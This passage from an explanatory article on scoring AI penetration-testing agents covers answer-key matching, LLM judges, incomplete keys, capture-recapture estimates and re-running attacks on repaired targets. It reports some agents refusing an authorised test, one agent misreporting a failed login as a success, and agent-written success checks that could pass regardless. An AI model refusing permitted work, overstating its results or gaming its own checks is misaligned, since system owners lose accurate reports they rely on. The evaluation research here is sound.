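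The judge can match one finding to several entries. This is deliberate, because findings and entries can be too vague for an exact match. The evaluators therefore can't simply count the matches.

The missing permission check shows why. Suppose the key has separate entries for orders and invoices, and a report contains three findings about them:

| | Entry 1: orders | Entry 2: invoices |
|---|---|---|
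| Finding 1: "Customers can open other customers' documents" | yes | yes |
| Finding 2: "Changing the order number shows another customer's order" | yes | no |
| Finding 3: "The order page does not check who owns an order" | yes | no |

Counting every yes would give four matches for two vulnerabilities. A greedy method goes down the list of findings and gives each one the first free entry it fits. Finding 1 takes entry 1, which leaves no entry that fits finding 2 or 3, so the report gets one match. If findings 1 and 2 were in the opposite order, the same method would give two matches.

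To remove this dependence on order, Conde and colleagues look for the assignment with the most matches. In mathematical terms, the findings and entries form a bipartite graph, meaning a network with two groups of points and links only between the groups. Each yes is a link. Write y(i, j) = 1 if the judge linked finding i to entry j, and x(i, j) = 1 if finding i gets the credit for entry j. Both are otherwise 0. The task is then:

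maximise the sum of all x(i, j)

subject to x(i, j) ≤ y(i, j), at most one credit per finding, and at most one credit per entry

In the example, finding 2 can be matched to entry 1 if finding 1 is matched to entry 2 instead. Finding 3 then cannot be matched, because finding 2 fits no other entry. The maximum is two matches, and finding 3 is a duplicate. The researchers use the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method for assignment problems, which reliably finds the maximum in much larger tables.

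Conde and colleagues then count a finding with a credit as a true positive, a finding with no yes from the judge as a false positive, and a finding with at least one yes but no credit as a duplicate. Precision excludes duplicates, so an agent can report one vulnerability ten times without lowering its precision, although the owner still has to read all ten findings. The researchers report the number of duplicates separately, which makes this repetition visible.

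The duplicate count also needs careful interpretation. If two real vulnerabilities have very similar descriptions, the judge may link correct findings of both to only one entry. One finding is then counted as a duplicate even though the agent did not repeat itself. Conde and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that experts periodically review entries that are repeatedly matched to several findings.

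### Credit for vague findings

The maximum assignment resolves every ambiguity in the report's favour. In the table above, finding 1 got credit for the invoice entry because that entry was free. The agent may have tested the invoice page and summarised the result badly, or it may have seen one leaked order and written a broad sentence about "documents". The report gets two matches in either case, whereas an agent that accurately reported only the orders would get one.

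The limit of one credit per finding only partly prevents this. A report can't get credit for every permission flaw in the answer key with a single sentence about poor access control, but it might get credit for five flaws with five differently worded sentences. The algorithm also can't select the clearest finding, because the judge answers only yes or no.

Vagueness also makes severity scores unstable. In the Ethiack scoring, a match with a critical entry earns 50 points and a match with a low one earns 3. A finding that could fit either counts as one match whichever entry it is assigned to. If the assignment method only maximises the number of matches, a tie-break may therefore decide 47 points.

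To see how much ambiguous matches affect the score, evaluators can score the report again, counting only findings that the judge linked to exactly one entry. In the example, recall on the two entries falls from 2/2 to 1/2. The second score is too strict if the entries themselves are hard to tell apart, but if the two scores differ widely, someone needs to read the ambiguous findings.

A more direct test is to repair the vulnerability and see whether the agent still reports it. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (Liu and Böhme, 2026) applied this test to tools that audit source code. Each tool examined 50 functions that contained a known vulnerability, then the same functions after repair. Creed, the researchers' own tool, correctly described 39 of the 50 vulnerabilities, but in 6 of those cases also made a matching report about the repaired code. Claude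 Sonnet 4.6, given a general prompt to look for vulnerabilities and extra time to reason, correctly described 34 and repeated 8 of them after the repair.

Some of the findings repeated after a repair may be correct, since a repair can be incomplete. Still, a finding that fits the code equally well before and after the repair is weak evidence that the tool noticed the defect. The same test would work on a running shop, but it would require a second penetration test. The evaluators would also need several runs, because an agent may drop a finding between runs for reasons unrelated to the repair.

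### How often LLM matchers agree with experts

Conde and colleagues checked their matcher against security researchers' manual reviews of findings from the experiments. They selected 50 findings, of which 25 were true, each matching a different entry, and 25 were false. Four models (DeepSeek 3.1, Gemini 3 Flash, GPT 5.4 Mini and Haiku 4.5) each sorted all 50 three times. Gemini 3 Flash and GPT 5.4 Mini did well. GPT 5.4 Mini made about one error per run, labelling a true finding as a duplicate, and became the matcher for the main experiments.

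One error in 50 findings is a rate of 2%, but the standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 11%. The sample size is still 50 after three runs, because each run used the same findings. The runs show that the model's answers are mostly consistent, but it could be making the same mistakes each time. Even if the matcher rejected all 25 false findings, its true rate of accepting such findings could still be as high as about 14%.

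The error rate also depends on which 50 findings the team selected from a larger reviewed set. The team used the same 50 both to pick the best of four models and to report its error rate, which tends to make the result look slightly better than it is. Every true finding among the 50 matched a different entry, so the sample did not test whether the matcher recognises real duplicates.

A longer key also gives a false finding more chances to match. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 1% of the pairs that don't match, and that these errors are independent. A false finding would have a 9.6% chance of matching at least one of the shop's 10 entries, and a 45% chance with the 60 entries for vuln-bank, the mock bank. Real errors are not independent, so these figures are rough. Still, a matcher that works on a short key should be tested again on a long one.

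Liu and Böhme offer better evidence on wrong acceptances. Their judge, GPT-5.4, received more information than the Ethiack judge: the public description of the vulnerability, the developer's message about the repair and the repaired code. It accepted a finding only if the explanation fitted that evidence, including the root cause and the conditions that make the flaw exploitable. Two doctoral students in security separately labelled 50 findings, randomly drawn from the output of five tools, without seeing the judge's answers. The students agreed with each other on all 50, and the judge agreed with them on 48.

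In both errors, the judge had rejected a correct finding. The researchers also checked every match the judge accepted in the whole evaluation and found one mistake. The five tools had 122 confirmed matches in total, so under 1% of the accepted matches were wrong.

The 96% agreement is less informative about wrong rejections. The tools produced 912 findings, and if about 122 of those were matches, a random sample of 50 would contain only about seven. The judge would be right to reject the rest, and many of those decisions were probably easy. Two errors among the seven true matches would be a poor result. A separate review of Creed's failures is more reassuring. It attributed 2 of the tool's 11 missed vulnerabilities to the judge, so the judge wrongly rejected 2 of the 41 that Creed had found, or about 5%. Correcting those errors would raise Creed's recall from 78% to 82%.

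Samples of this size are enough to reject a bad matcher, but not to show that one agent beats another by three points of recall, particularly if the matcher makes more mistakes with one agent's findings than with the other's. The Airbnb study may show such a difference. On the 40 cases where agents reviewed a code change, its judge answered "unknown" seven times for Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only once each for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri suspect that the judge has trouble with certain ways of writing a finding. The judge was also GPT-5.5, one of the models under test, and they have not measured whether it favoured its own findings. Liu and Böhme used a different company's model as their judge to avoid that problem.

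A better validation would use a few hundred findings and include real duplicates, vague findings and near misses, such as an SQL injection on a neighbouring page. It would report wrong acceptances and wrong rejections separately for each agent. This would take experts several days, which is little compared with the work of building a key.

### Asking whether the fix would work

Unlike the Ethiack judge, the Airbnb judge assesses whether a developer who acted on an agent's findings would have substantially mitigated the known vulnerability. Its input is the description of the vulnerability and all of the agent's findings. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri count a vulnerability as discovered only if the judge's answer is yes.

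This test is stricter for most findings. Suppose a report correctly locates the SQL injection in the order search but recommends blocking quotation marks. A judge that compares descriptions would probably accept the finding, but the answer to the Airbnb question should be no if an attacker can get around the block.

It is also strict about location. In one of Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri's cases, the known vulnerability let people read private messages through one endpoint (an address where a program accepts requests). Sonnet 4.6 reported eight findings about missing permission checks on five related endpoints in the same service. All eight could be genuine, but the case counted as a miss because repairing those endpoints would have left the messages exposed. This is correct for measuring recall on this vulnerability, but it gives the report no credit for several others it may have found.

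Sometimes, however, the question is more lenient. Advice to "add an ownership check to every page that shows customer data" would fix the invoice leak even if the agent had never opened an invoice. Sweeping advice can therefore earn credit for the same reason a vague finding can. The word "substantially" also leaves room for judgement when a fix stops the leak on the order page but not on the invoice page.

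If a single finding recommends repairing the function that orders and invoices share, that repair would resolve both leaks. Evaluators who ask whether the repair would resolve each known vulnerability would therefore credit the finding for both. One-to-one assignment would credit it only once, which would reward an agent for splitting one repair into two findings.

The weakness is that the judge has to predict the effect of a repair that nobody has made. On a practice target, the evaluators can instead make the recommended change and repeat the original attack.

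## Scores when the list is incomplete or missing

So far, the evaluators in the invented web shop example have counted all six unmatched findings as false, five in Report A and one in Report B. But any of them could describe a real vulnerability that is missing from the answer key.

### What an unmatched finding does to the scores

If an unmatched finding is false, the scores are correct. If it is real, the report's score should include one more true finding, and the key is missing an entry. Adding that entry changes the recall of every report on the shop, including those that don't mention the finding.

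Evaluators can calculate the range of possible precision scores before anyone reviews the findings. A's precision is 54.5% if all five of its unmatched findings are false and 100% if all five are real. B's is either 80% or 100%. Evaluators therefore can't conclude from the key alone that B is the more accurate report.

Now suppose that security experts test all six findings on the shop. They confirm two of A's as real vulnerabilities of medium severity and reject the other four. The key grows from 10 entries to 12:

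| | Key of 10 | Key of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Report A, precision | 6/11 = 54.5% | 8/11 = 72.7% |
| Report A, recall | 6/10 = 60% | 8/12 = 66.7% |
| Report A, F1 | 57.1% | 69.6% |
| Report B, precision | 4/5 = 80% | 4/5 = 80% |
| Report B, recall | 4/10 = 40% | 4/12 = 33.3% |
| Report B, F1 | 53.3% | 47.1% |

B's recall falls by nearly seven points although its text is unchanged. A's F1 lead grows from about 4 points to more than 22, and A still omits both critical vulnerabilities.

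A list can miss most of the real problems that agents report. *Active-SWE* (2026) tested whether coding agents could find ordinary software bugs without a bug report to guide them. Human experts compared the agents' validated bugs with those already on record. The record included 48.0% of Claude Opus 4.8's validated bugs, 15.6% of GLM-5.2's and 9.6% of GPT-5.5's. If evaluators had treated every unrecorded bug as false, they would have rejected more than half of each agent's validated bugs. GPT-5.5 would have had the largest share rejected, even though it had the most validated bugs.

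Lists of security vulnerabilities also have gaps, though they may be more complete than lists of ordinary bugs. In the AI Cyber Challenge, run by the US defence research agency DARPA, automated systems searched open-source software for flaws that the organisers had planted. The winning systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that weren't part of the contest, according to Aggarwal and Singh in *The New Era of AI Vulnerability Discovery*, a blog post from the security company HackerOne. An evaluator using only the list of planted flaws would have counted all 18 as false alarms. Answer keys made from past repairs have a similar weakness if, as *PROBE* (2026) concludes, coding agents find different bugs from the ones that maintainers fix.

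### A key that grows, and whom it favours

Conde and colleagues count unmatched findings as false at first. Experts periodically review new kinds of unmatched findings and add the real ones to the key, and the software then rescores the agents. The researchers expect these reviews to need less manual work as a target matures.

Until there is a review, nobody knows how much of an agent's false-positive rate comes from gaps in the key. On xben-090, the former hacking challenge, even agents that reported few findings tended to have high false-positive rates. Conde and colleagues blame the quality of the agents' output. They may well be right, but a key with missing entries would produce the same pattern. Ho was more cautious in the Stanford pilot, listing unmatched findings as "extra reported findings" and calling the resulting score a "precision proxy".

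Reviewing unmatched findings makes the key more complete, but it also favours the agents whose findings the experts have reviewed, so the ranking of two agents can depend on when the review takes place. In the shop, A's two discoveries are now in the key used to score every other agent. Suppose a third agent then tests the shop and reports nine real vulnerabilities, seven in the key and two new. Before the next review, its recall would be 7/12, or 58.3%, about eight percentage points below A's. After the review, the key would have 14 entries, so the third agent's recall would rise to 9/14, or 64.3%, and A's would fall to 8/14, or 57.1%.

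Researchers who evaluate search engines call this problem pooling bias. Nobody can read millions of documents to find every relevant one, so assessors pool the documents that the participating search engines ranked near the top, judge only those, and treat the rest as irrelevant. A later search engine gets no credit for retrieving a relevant document that no participant ranked highly.

Evaluators can estimate the bias by removing the entries that came only from one agent's findings and scoring that agent again. Without its two contributions, A's recall drops 6.7 points to 60%, which is roughly the disadvantage A would have had as a latecomer. When evaluators compare a new agent with an old one, they should review the new agent's unmatched findings first and then score both against the same version of the key, which requires keeping the old reports.

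### Airbnb's results and the findings outside its key

Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did not measure precision. Their key contains only vulnerabilities that somebody reported and Airbnb confirmed, so they don't treat a finding outside it as false. They suggest that others could measure precision with labelled findings on code that has no known vulnerabilities. Somebody would still have to check each finding, because that code may contain unknown vulnerabilities.

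They report a discovery rate, which is the share of cases where the judge credited the agent with the known vulnerability. Each case has only one, so this is a form of recall. The agents either reviewed the change that introduced the vulnerability or searched code that still contained it. The brackets give 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Reviewing a change (40 cases) | Searching the code (49 cases) |
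|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 52.5% (37.5–67.1%) | 61.2% (47.2–73.6%) |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 32.5% (20.1–48.0%) | 71.4% (57.6–82.2%) |
| Opus 4.7 | 17.5% (8.7–32.0%) | 36.7% (24.7–50.7%) |

GPT-5.5 came first at reviewing changes and Sonnet 4.6 came first at searching the code, but neither gap between them is statistically significant (p = 0.07 and p = 0.29). After a correction for the number of comparisons, only GPT-5.5's lead over Opus 4.7 at reviewing changes remains significant. Each figure comes from a single run. The rates in the paper's abstract are slightly different (57% for GPT-5.5 at reviewing changes and 69% for Sonnet 4.6 at searching the code) because they were measured after one round of automatic prompt improvement, which had no clear effect on any model.

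The instructions probably explain part of the difference between the tasks. Agents reviewing changes were told to look only for newly introduced problems and to prefer missing a theoretical issue over raising a false alarm. Opus 4.7 returned an empty list in 12 of the 40 cases without opening any files. Agents searching the code were told to do a broad audit and were given worked examples of vulnerabilities. All three models made roughly two to three times as many tool calls in that task. They also started from a list of modified files. If these were the files changed in the later repair, the list showed the agents roughly where to look, and they would probably find less without it.

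The cases that Sonnet 4.6 missed show what a recall-only score leaves out. When it searched the code and missed the known vulnerability, it always reported something else, on average five findings per case. The private-message case, with its eight findings about neighbouring endpoints, was one of these. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri conclude that Sonnet 4.6 found several real vulnerabilities in most of the missed cases, but they don't report that anyone confirmed them. (They also count nine missed cases, although a rate of 71.4% leaves 14 of 49 without a credit. They don't explain the difference, but the judge may have answered "unknown" in the other five.)

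Nine cases with five findings each give about 45 findings, which could be the most valuable part of the output or a week of wasted work. The discovery rate would be the same either way, and also if Sonnet 4.6 had reported nothing in those cases, as it did for 74% of the changes it missed. Reporting everything slightly suspicious can raise an agent's score but never lower it, although the prompts limited this by telling agents to leave out findings below 70% confidence.

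Someone at Airbnb could settle the question by reading the 45 findings. Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri leave this to other evaluations, but reading even a random sample of 20 would have helped a lot in deciding whether to deploy the model.

### A live network without a key

A client's real system usually has no answer key. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) compared human and AI testers on a university's working computer science network of about 8,000 machines. They paid ten professionals a flat $2,000 each and asked each to work at least ten hours. They also ran six existing agent setups and two versions of their own system, ARTEMIS, in which a supervising model hands tasks to sub-agents. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but the researchers scored only the first ten.

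The researchers checked the submissions with the university's IT staff instead of matching findings against a list. The staff also repaired the vulnerabilities. The researchers marked each submission as valid, duplicate or not valid and gave every valid one a severity, which could differ a lot from the tester's own rating. One participant rated an open directory with 27,000 users as "informational", but the final rating was critical.

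Each valid finding then earned points for technical complexity and for severity:

total score = sum of (complexity + severity points)

complexity = detection difficulty + exploit difficulty, if the tester exploited the vulnerability

complexity = detection difficulty − 0.2 × exploit difficulty, if the tester only verified it

Severity was worth 8 points for critical, 5 for high, 3 for medium, 2 for low and 1 for informational. For example, some participants found a workstation that let anyone control its screen remotely without a password. This flaw had a detection difficulty of 2, an exploit difficulty of 8 and low severity. Verifying it earned 2 − 1.6 + 2 = 2.4 points, while exploiting it would have earned 12.

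Lin and colleagues wanted to reward skill, and they say openly that this departs from normal practice, which favours vulnerabilities that are easy to exploit. A client would probably object to the result. The score also has no deduction for false submissions, so a tester could send in a hundred guesses without losing a point. The share of valid submissions has to be read next to it:

| Tester | Submissions | Valid | Total score |
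|---|---|---|---|
| Highest-scoring professional | 13 | 100% | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with several models | 11 | 82% | 95.2 |
| Second-highest professional | 8 | 100% | 90.0 |
| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 11 | 55% | 53.2 |
| Codex with GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 100% | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 7 | 57% | 23.6 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 5 | 80% | 19.4 |

The better version of ARTEMIS outscored nine of the ten professionals, and the other outscored five. Claude Code and an agent called MAPTA refused the task, and a third system, Incalmo, stalled early, so all three found nothing. If only severity counted, ARTEMIS would still be second, but a different professional would be first. The researchers designed a second version of ARTEMIS's software after studying how one participant had attacked this same network, and they don't say whether that version produced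 the scores above, so ARTEMIS may have had some help.

The professionals were much more accurate than ARTEMIS. Of their 71 submissions, 69 were valid, one was a duplicate and one was not valid. The two versions of ARTEMIS made 22 submissions, of which 15 were valid, one was a duplicate and six were not valid. ARTEMIS made these invalid submissions even though it has a module that tries to reproduce each vulnerability first. In one error, it reported that a default password had worked because the server answered "200 OK", but the server had sent it back to the login page.

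Some of the invalid submissions may have accurately described something the university didn't mind. Three of the GPT-5 version's four invalid submissions concerned publicly accessible web pages built with a tool called Streamlit. Spring (2023), in *An Analysis of How Many Undiscovered Vulnerabilities Remain in Information Systems*, points out that whether something is a vulnerability depends on the owner's security policy. For example, one organisation may deliberately run a server that answers address queries from the whole internet, while another would consider it a flaw. Asking the client's IT staff settles this better than any answer key could, at least for that client.

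The study can't provide recall, but the pooled list of 49 different vulnerabilities that the professionals found gives a rough substitute. The most productive professionals had 13 valid findings each, or 27% of the 49, and the better version of ARTEMIS had nine, or at most 18%. These percentages are upper limits on recall, because the network also had vulnerabilities that none of the professionals found. One was a default password on an old Dell management server. Modern browsers wouldn't load its login page, so the professionals gave up, but both versions of ARTEMIS got in from the command line.

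Eighty percent of the professionals used TinyPilot, a remote-control device with a graphical interface, to take over a Windows machine. ARTEMIS reported only minor configuration mistakes on the device and moved on.

### Estimating what nobody found

Biologists use a method called capture–recapture to estimate the size of animal populations they can't count directly. *The Undiscovered* (Geer, 2015) explains it with frogs. Biologists catch some frogs in a pond, mark them and let them go. A week later, they catch another batch and see what share has marks. If a tenth do, the first batch was probably about a tenth of all the frogs.

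The same logic works for vulnerabilities if two testers examine one target separately. Suppose they test an invented booking site, and experts confirm 12 of the first tester's findings and 10 of the second's. Six vulnerabilities are in both reports, so the testers have found 16 different ones. The second tester found 6 of the first tester's 12, which suggests that she finds about half of what is there. Her 10 findings are then about half of the total:

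estimated total = 12 × 10 ÷ 6 = 20

So about four vulnerabilities remain that neither tester found. The first tester's recall would be 12/20, or 60%, without an answer key.

With such small numbers the estimate is rough. Geer recommends a corrected formula, which adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result. It gives 13 × 11 ÷ 7 − 1, or 19.4. *What Prediction Markets Can See* (2026), a study in an unrelated field, gives the matching formula for the variance:

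variance = (13 × 11 × 6 × 4) ÷ (7² × 8) = 8.8

The numbers 6 and 4 count the vulnerabilities that only the first tester and only the second tester found, respectively. The 95% interval for the total runs from about 14 to 25, but the testers have already found 16, so the useful range is 16 to about 25.

The method also rests on several assumptions:

- The target stays the same between the tests. If the owner repairs the first tester's findings early, the second tester can't find them again.
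- The findings are real. A false finding almost never turns up in the other report, so it inflates the estimate.
- The evaluators recognise when two findings describe the same vulnerability. If they miss one of the six shared ones, the estimate rises from 20 to 24.
- The testers work independently, and every vulnerability is equally easy to find.

The last assumption is almost never true. Suppose a site has 10 easy vulnerabilities, which each tester has a 90% chance of finding, and 20 hard ones, which each has a 10% chance of finding. On average, each tester finds 11 vulnerabilities, and the two have 8.3 in common, nearly all of them easy. The estimate is 11 × 11 ÷ 8.3, or 14.6, but the true total is 30. The search looks almost complete only because both testers found most of the easy vulnerabilities.

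If neither tester can find the hard vulnerabilities at all, they have no effect on the estimate. AI agents probably have many such shared blind spots, especially if they run on the same model. In the Airbnb study, all three models consistently missed four kinds of vulnerability:

- errors in business logic and ways to exhaust a server's resources;
- known flaws in third-party libraries;
- leaks of individual data fields that only insiders know to be sensitive;
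- attacks that pass through many layers of the software.

Two agents with these weaknesses could agree on nearly everything and still leave most of the problems in place.

Combining testers who work differently should help. In *Vulnerability Detection is Just the Beginning* (2021), every detection technique found types of weakness that the others missed. But the estimate can also be too high. For example, if one tester concentrates on the payment page and the other on the administration area, they would share few findings because they looked in different places.

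In 2015, Geer proposed that three or more teams run independent penetration tests on the same target. He knew of nobody who had used the method for undiscovered vulnerabilities, and published examples from real penetration tests still seem to be lacking. Microsoft's *Estimating Hidden Bug Count* applies it to security bugs, but with fictitious numbers. *Vulnerability Forecasting* (2020) describes a version in which a security team finds vulnerabilities, leaves them unfixed, and sees which ones the quality-assurance team finds. It warns that the answer may have little value if developers change the code quickly.

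A related method is more developed in fuzzing, where a program feeds software automatically generated inputs to make it fail. *STADS* (2018) uses formulas from ecology to estimate the chance that the next input will reveal something new. A fuzzer can produce enormous numbers of inputs, so it has far more data for such an estimate than two penetration testers with a dozen findings each.

The university study has enough published detail to try capture–recapture on real testers. The two highest-scoring professionals had 13 and 8 valid findings. Judging by the titles, they shared only one, a default password on the Dell management servers. The simple formula gives 13 × 8 ÷ 1, or 104 vulnerabilities, and the corrected one gives 62. The 95% interval for the corrected estimate runs from below 20, the number these two had already found, to 120. With only one shared finding, the method shows little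 except that there was more to find, which the other eight professionals had already demonstrated.

Geer also describes a variant for targets that the owner repairs between tests. If two equal efforts find n₁ and then n₂ vulnerabilities, the original total is about n₁² ÷ (n₁ − n₂). Aggarwal and Singh use this formula to argue that software has far more vulnerabilities than people assumed. In their example, an AI system finds 800 and then 720, which gives an estimated total of 8,000. These numbers are hypothetical, so they can't support the conclusion. The estimate is also very sensitive to the second count. If the second search had found 760, the estimate would have doubled to 16,000.

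Spring rejects the idea of a fixed total. He cites results in the theory of computing showing that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given property of behaviour. From this he argues that nobody can list all the vulnerabilities in modern software, and that the supply of undiscovered ones is unlimited for practical purposes. Even if no procedure can list them all, it is debatable whether a small web shop always has more to find. But if Spring is right, recall against the full ground truth is meaningless, and an estimate of 20 for the booking site can only refer to the vulnerabilities that similar testers would find with similar methods.

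## Accuracy: whether each reported finding is true

Precision counts each finding as either true or false. In the invented web shop, after experts tested the unmatched findings, 8 of Report A's 11 findings and 4 of Report B's 5 counted as true. But a finding makes at least six claims, and this judgment usually covers only the first two, so a finding that describes a real vulnerability can count as true even if it gives the wrong line of code.

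The finding about SQL injection in the order search shows how each claim can fail on its own:

| Claim | How it could be false | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | The search text never reaches the database | Attack the shop or read the code |
| Location | The injection is in the product search | Attack the page that the report names |
| Exploitability | The attack only works for an administrator | Attack with an ordinary customer's account |
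| Cause | The sort menu lets the attack in, and the search text is harmless | Repair the stated cause and attack again |
| Severity | The query can only return public product data | See what the attack achieves |
| Fix | The recommended filter stops one form of the attack | Apply the fix and try other forms |

If the vulnerability doesn't exist, there is no cause or severity to grade, so evaluators should score those claims only on findings that describe a real vulnerability, and say that they did so. Suppose the experts find that A names the right cause for 5 of its 8 true findings and B for all 4. Then 45.5% of A's findings (5 of 11) are real and correctly explained, compared with 80% of B's (4 of 5), a much larger gap than the seven-point difference in their precision.

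Small error rates in individual claims also add up across a finding. If each claim is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, only 53% of findings are right on all six claims. In practice, the errors tend to cluster, because someone who misunderstands the cause will probably recommend the wrong fix too.

### Real defects that an attacker cannot use

In *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026) describe using agents to look for vulnerabilities in operating systems, web applications and firmware, the software built into devices. In one device's firmware, an agent found code that set the Bluetooth encryption keys to blank and reported a vulnerability. The agent was right about what the code did, but when a human operator insisted on validation, it examined captured Bluetooth traffic and found that the device wasn't using encryption. The device's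 configuration never activated the code with the blank keys.

An expert who checked this finding by reading the quoted lines might well have accepted it. The missing encryption could deserve its own finding, depending on what the device transmits, but that finding would have a different cause and fix.

Whether a flaw is exploitable also depends on who the attacker is. Another agent reported an automated job on the code-hosting site GitHub that exposed the cloud credentials of several critical applications. Only a developer with access to the organisation's GitHub credentials could start the job, so Bajaj and colleagues counted the report as a false positive. A company worried about disgruntled employees might disagree, so evaluators need to state their threat model before judging findings.

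Agents often overlook a safeguard in another part of the program. When Bajaj and colleagues used agents to examine Windows drivers, most of the suspected vulnerabilities were false. In one kind of error, for instance, the agent ignored a length check in a function that the suspicious code called. The researchers eliminated many of the false suspicions with symbolic execution, which treats the input as an unknown and works out whether any value could reach the code and trigger the flaw. Because these were early suspicions, the share that were false is not a false-positive rate for finished reports. It does suggest that the accuracy of a report depends on how well the agent's suspicions are checked before they are included.

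A report can be more precise by separating the vulnerabilities a tester exploited from those the tester only verified, as Lin and colleagues did when they tested agents on a university network. "Verified" meant that the tester had confirmed every precondition for the vulnerability but had not demonstrated its impact, such as stolen data. In the shop, a database error after a customer types a quotation mark would be a reason to suspect an injection vulnerability, and obtaining a list of other customers' orders would be an exploit. If an agent writes "exploited" when it has only seen the error message, that claim is false even if the injection turns out to be real.

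### Right verdicts with the wrong cause

Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly labelled a C function as vulnerable but identified the wrong line as the cause. The function builds a text description of a network connection. The defect was in a call to `strncpy`, which copies text up to a stated limit and in this case could read beyond the end of the data. The model attributed the vulnerability to a call to `sprintf`, which writes text into memory without checking the length, and described the use of `strncpy` as "good practice".

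A developer who followed this explanation would probably replace `sprintf` with a safer command, close the ticket and leave the vulnerability in place. An evaluator who asked only whether the function was vulnerable would give the model full marks.

The example comes from *Beyond True or False* (Lu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which measured how often this happens with ten models: Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B, Llama 3.2-3B, GPT-3.5, DeepSeek-V3, Claude Sonnet 4, QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok-4. For each of 114 vulnerabilities from real software, each model saw the code twice, once before the repair and once after, along with related code such as the functions that call it.

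For every sample, the model had to say whether the code was vulnerable and explain why. It answered once with only the code, and once with a hint that named the type of weakness to look for. This produced 4,560 answers.

To grade the explanations, the researchers needed an answer key giving the cause of each vulnerability. GPT-5 drafted it from the public descriptions, the developers' discussions and the fixes. For 100 of the 114 vulnerabilities, two researchers independently worked out the cause without seeing GPT-5's version, and their answers matched it every time. People decided the other 14 because the evidence had seemed to conflict.

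GPT-5 was also the LLM judge. It accepted different wording but rejected explanations that named the wrong variable, function, path or check, or that were too generic to be specific to this code.

| Prompt | Correct verdicts | Wrong reasoning | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only | 1,172 | 406 | 34.6% |
| Type of weakness named | 1,222 | 319 | 26.1% |
| Both | 2,394 | 725 | 30.3% |

Lu and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 400 answers, half of which the judge had accepted. The judge was wrong about 9% of the explanations it rejected and 1.5% of those it accepted. If those rates also hold for the correct verdicts, correcting for them gives a share of about 28.6%, so the judge's errors don't explain the result.

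It is unclear how far the 30% applies elsewhere. The models gave the correct verdict in 2,394 of 4,560 answers, or 52.5%. Half of the samples were vulnerable, so random guessing would have scored about 50%. A model that guesses will often be right for the wrong reason, so a far more accurate model might have a much smaller share of such cases.

The 2,394 correct verdicts include cases in which a model correctly called repaired code safe. For example, Grok-4 had 128 correct verdicts with the code-only prompt, more than the 114 vulnerable samples. A penetration test report has no equivalent of these "safe" verdicts, so 30.3% only approximates the share of true findings that name the wrong cause.

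The models are also old by the standards of October 2026, and none of them could run anything. They only read excerpts of code, whereas a penetration tester attacks a working system and can learn from its responses. Lu and colleagues ran a small extra test with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, which could open other files in the project. The agents scored 78.5% and 81.4% on a version of F1 that counts a right verdict with the wrong cause as a miss. In the main test, Grok-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 scored roughly 29% to 50% on the same measure. Lu and colleagues don't name the test set they used for the agents, so part of the gap may be because one set was harder than the other.

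Another of their experiments suggests that a model that explains a vulnerability correctly may fail to do so when the code looks different. The researchers changed the appearance of 100 small test programs, for example by renaming variables and adding code that does nothing, without changing the vulnerability. With the code-only prompt, the average reasoning score fell by 26.7 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 69.1% to 22.9%.

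The study shows that a correct verdict is weak evidence for a correct explanation, although evaluators should not apply its 30% figure directly to penetration test reports. Evaluators who care about the cause have to grade it separately. For black-box tests, they should also let an agent write "cause not confirmed" without losing marks, because admitting that the cause is unknown helps a developer more than guessing confidently.

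### Repeating the attack

The best evidence for a finding is usually that someone else can follow its proof of concept and get the same result. The target should be reset to a clean state before they try. If an agent testing an online shop made its test account an administrator and later reported that the account could read every order, the attack would work on the altered shop but not on a fresh one.

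In *ATOBench*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested agents on OWASP Juice Shop, a practice application, and started each run from a clean state. Before each run, their software rebuilt the application, reloaded its starting data and checked that it behaved as expected. The agent also started with a new workspace and no cookies or login tokens from earlier runs. An evaluator who repeats a proof of concept needs the same reset and exactly the access the original tester had.

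A stronger test repeats the attack on a version of the target in which developers have repaired the vulnerability. *CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) did this for 1,507 past vulnerabilities in 188 software projects. An agent received the old code and a description of the vulnerability, and had to produce an input that triggered the vulnerability. The researchers compiled each program with sanitizers, checks that stop a program when it misuses memory. The input counted as a success only if it set off a sanitizer in the old version and not in the repaired one.

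Sanitizers don't detect when a shop shows an invoice to the wrong customer, because the program runs without error. *BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to such cases with 40 vulnerabilities in 25 real systems. One was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, which let a user delete somebody else's project because the code never checked who owned it.

For that case, a successful agent wrote a script that logged in as two users, tried to delete one user's project with the other's account, and checked whether the project was gone. The script deleted the project on the original version but failed after the researchers added the missing check. Because the two versions differ only in that check, this is good evidence that the vulnerability exists and that the missing check causes it.

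The comparison has several possible outcomes:

| Original version | Repaired version | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Attack works | Attack fails | The finding is about the repaired vulnerability |
| Attack works | Attack works | The repair is incomplete, the attack uses a different vulnerability, or the script reports success regardless |
| Attack fails | Attack fails | The finding is false, the steps are incomplete, or the attack is unreliable |

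A real vulnerability can therefore fail the test. Some of the inputs that agents produced for CyberGym also crashed the repaired version. Wang and colleagues analysed these inputs and found incomplete repairs and ten previously unknown vulnerabilities. The benchmark's main score counted the inputs as failures. For an open-ended penetration test, evaluators should read such cases before they mark any finding as false.

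Evaluators should also read the script. In BountyBench's task of finding new vulnerabilities, the agent writes the script that reports whether its own attack succeeded. A script that looked only for a particular error message could "succeed" on one version of the software and "fail" on the other without harming anything. Zhang and colleagues used the automatic check and also reviewed the agents' runs by hand.

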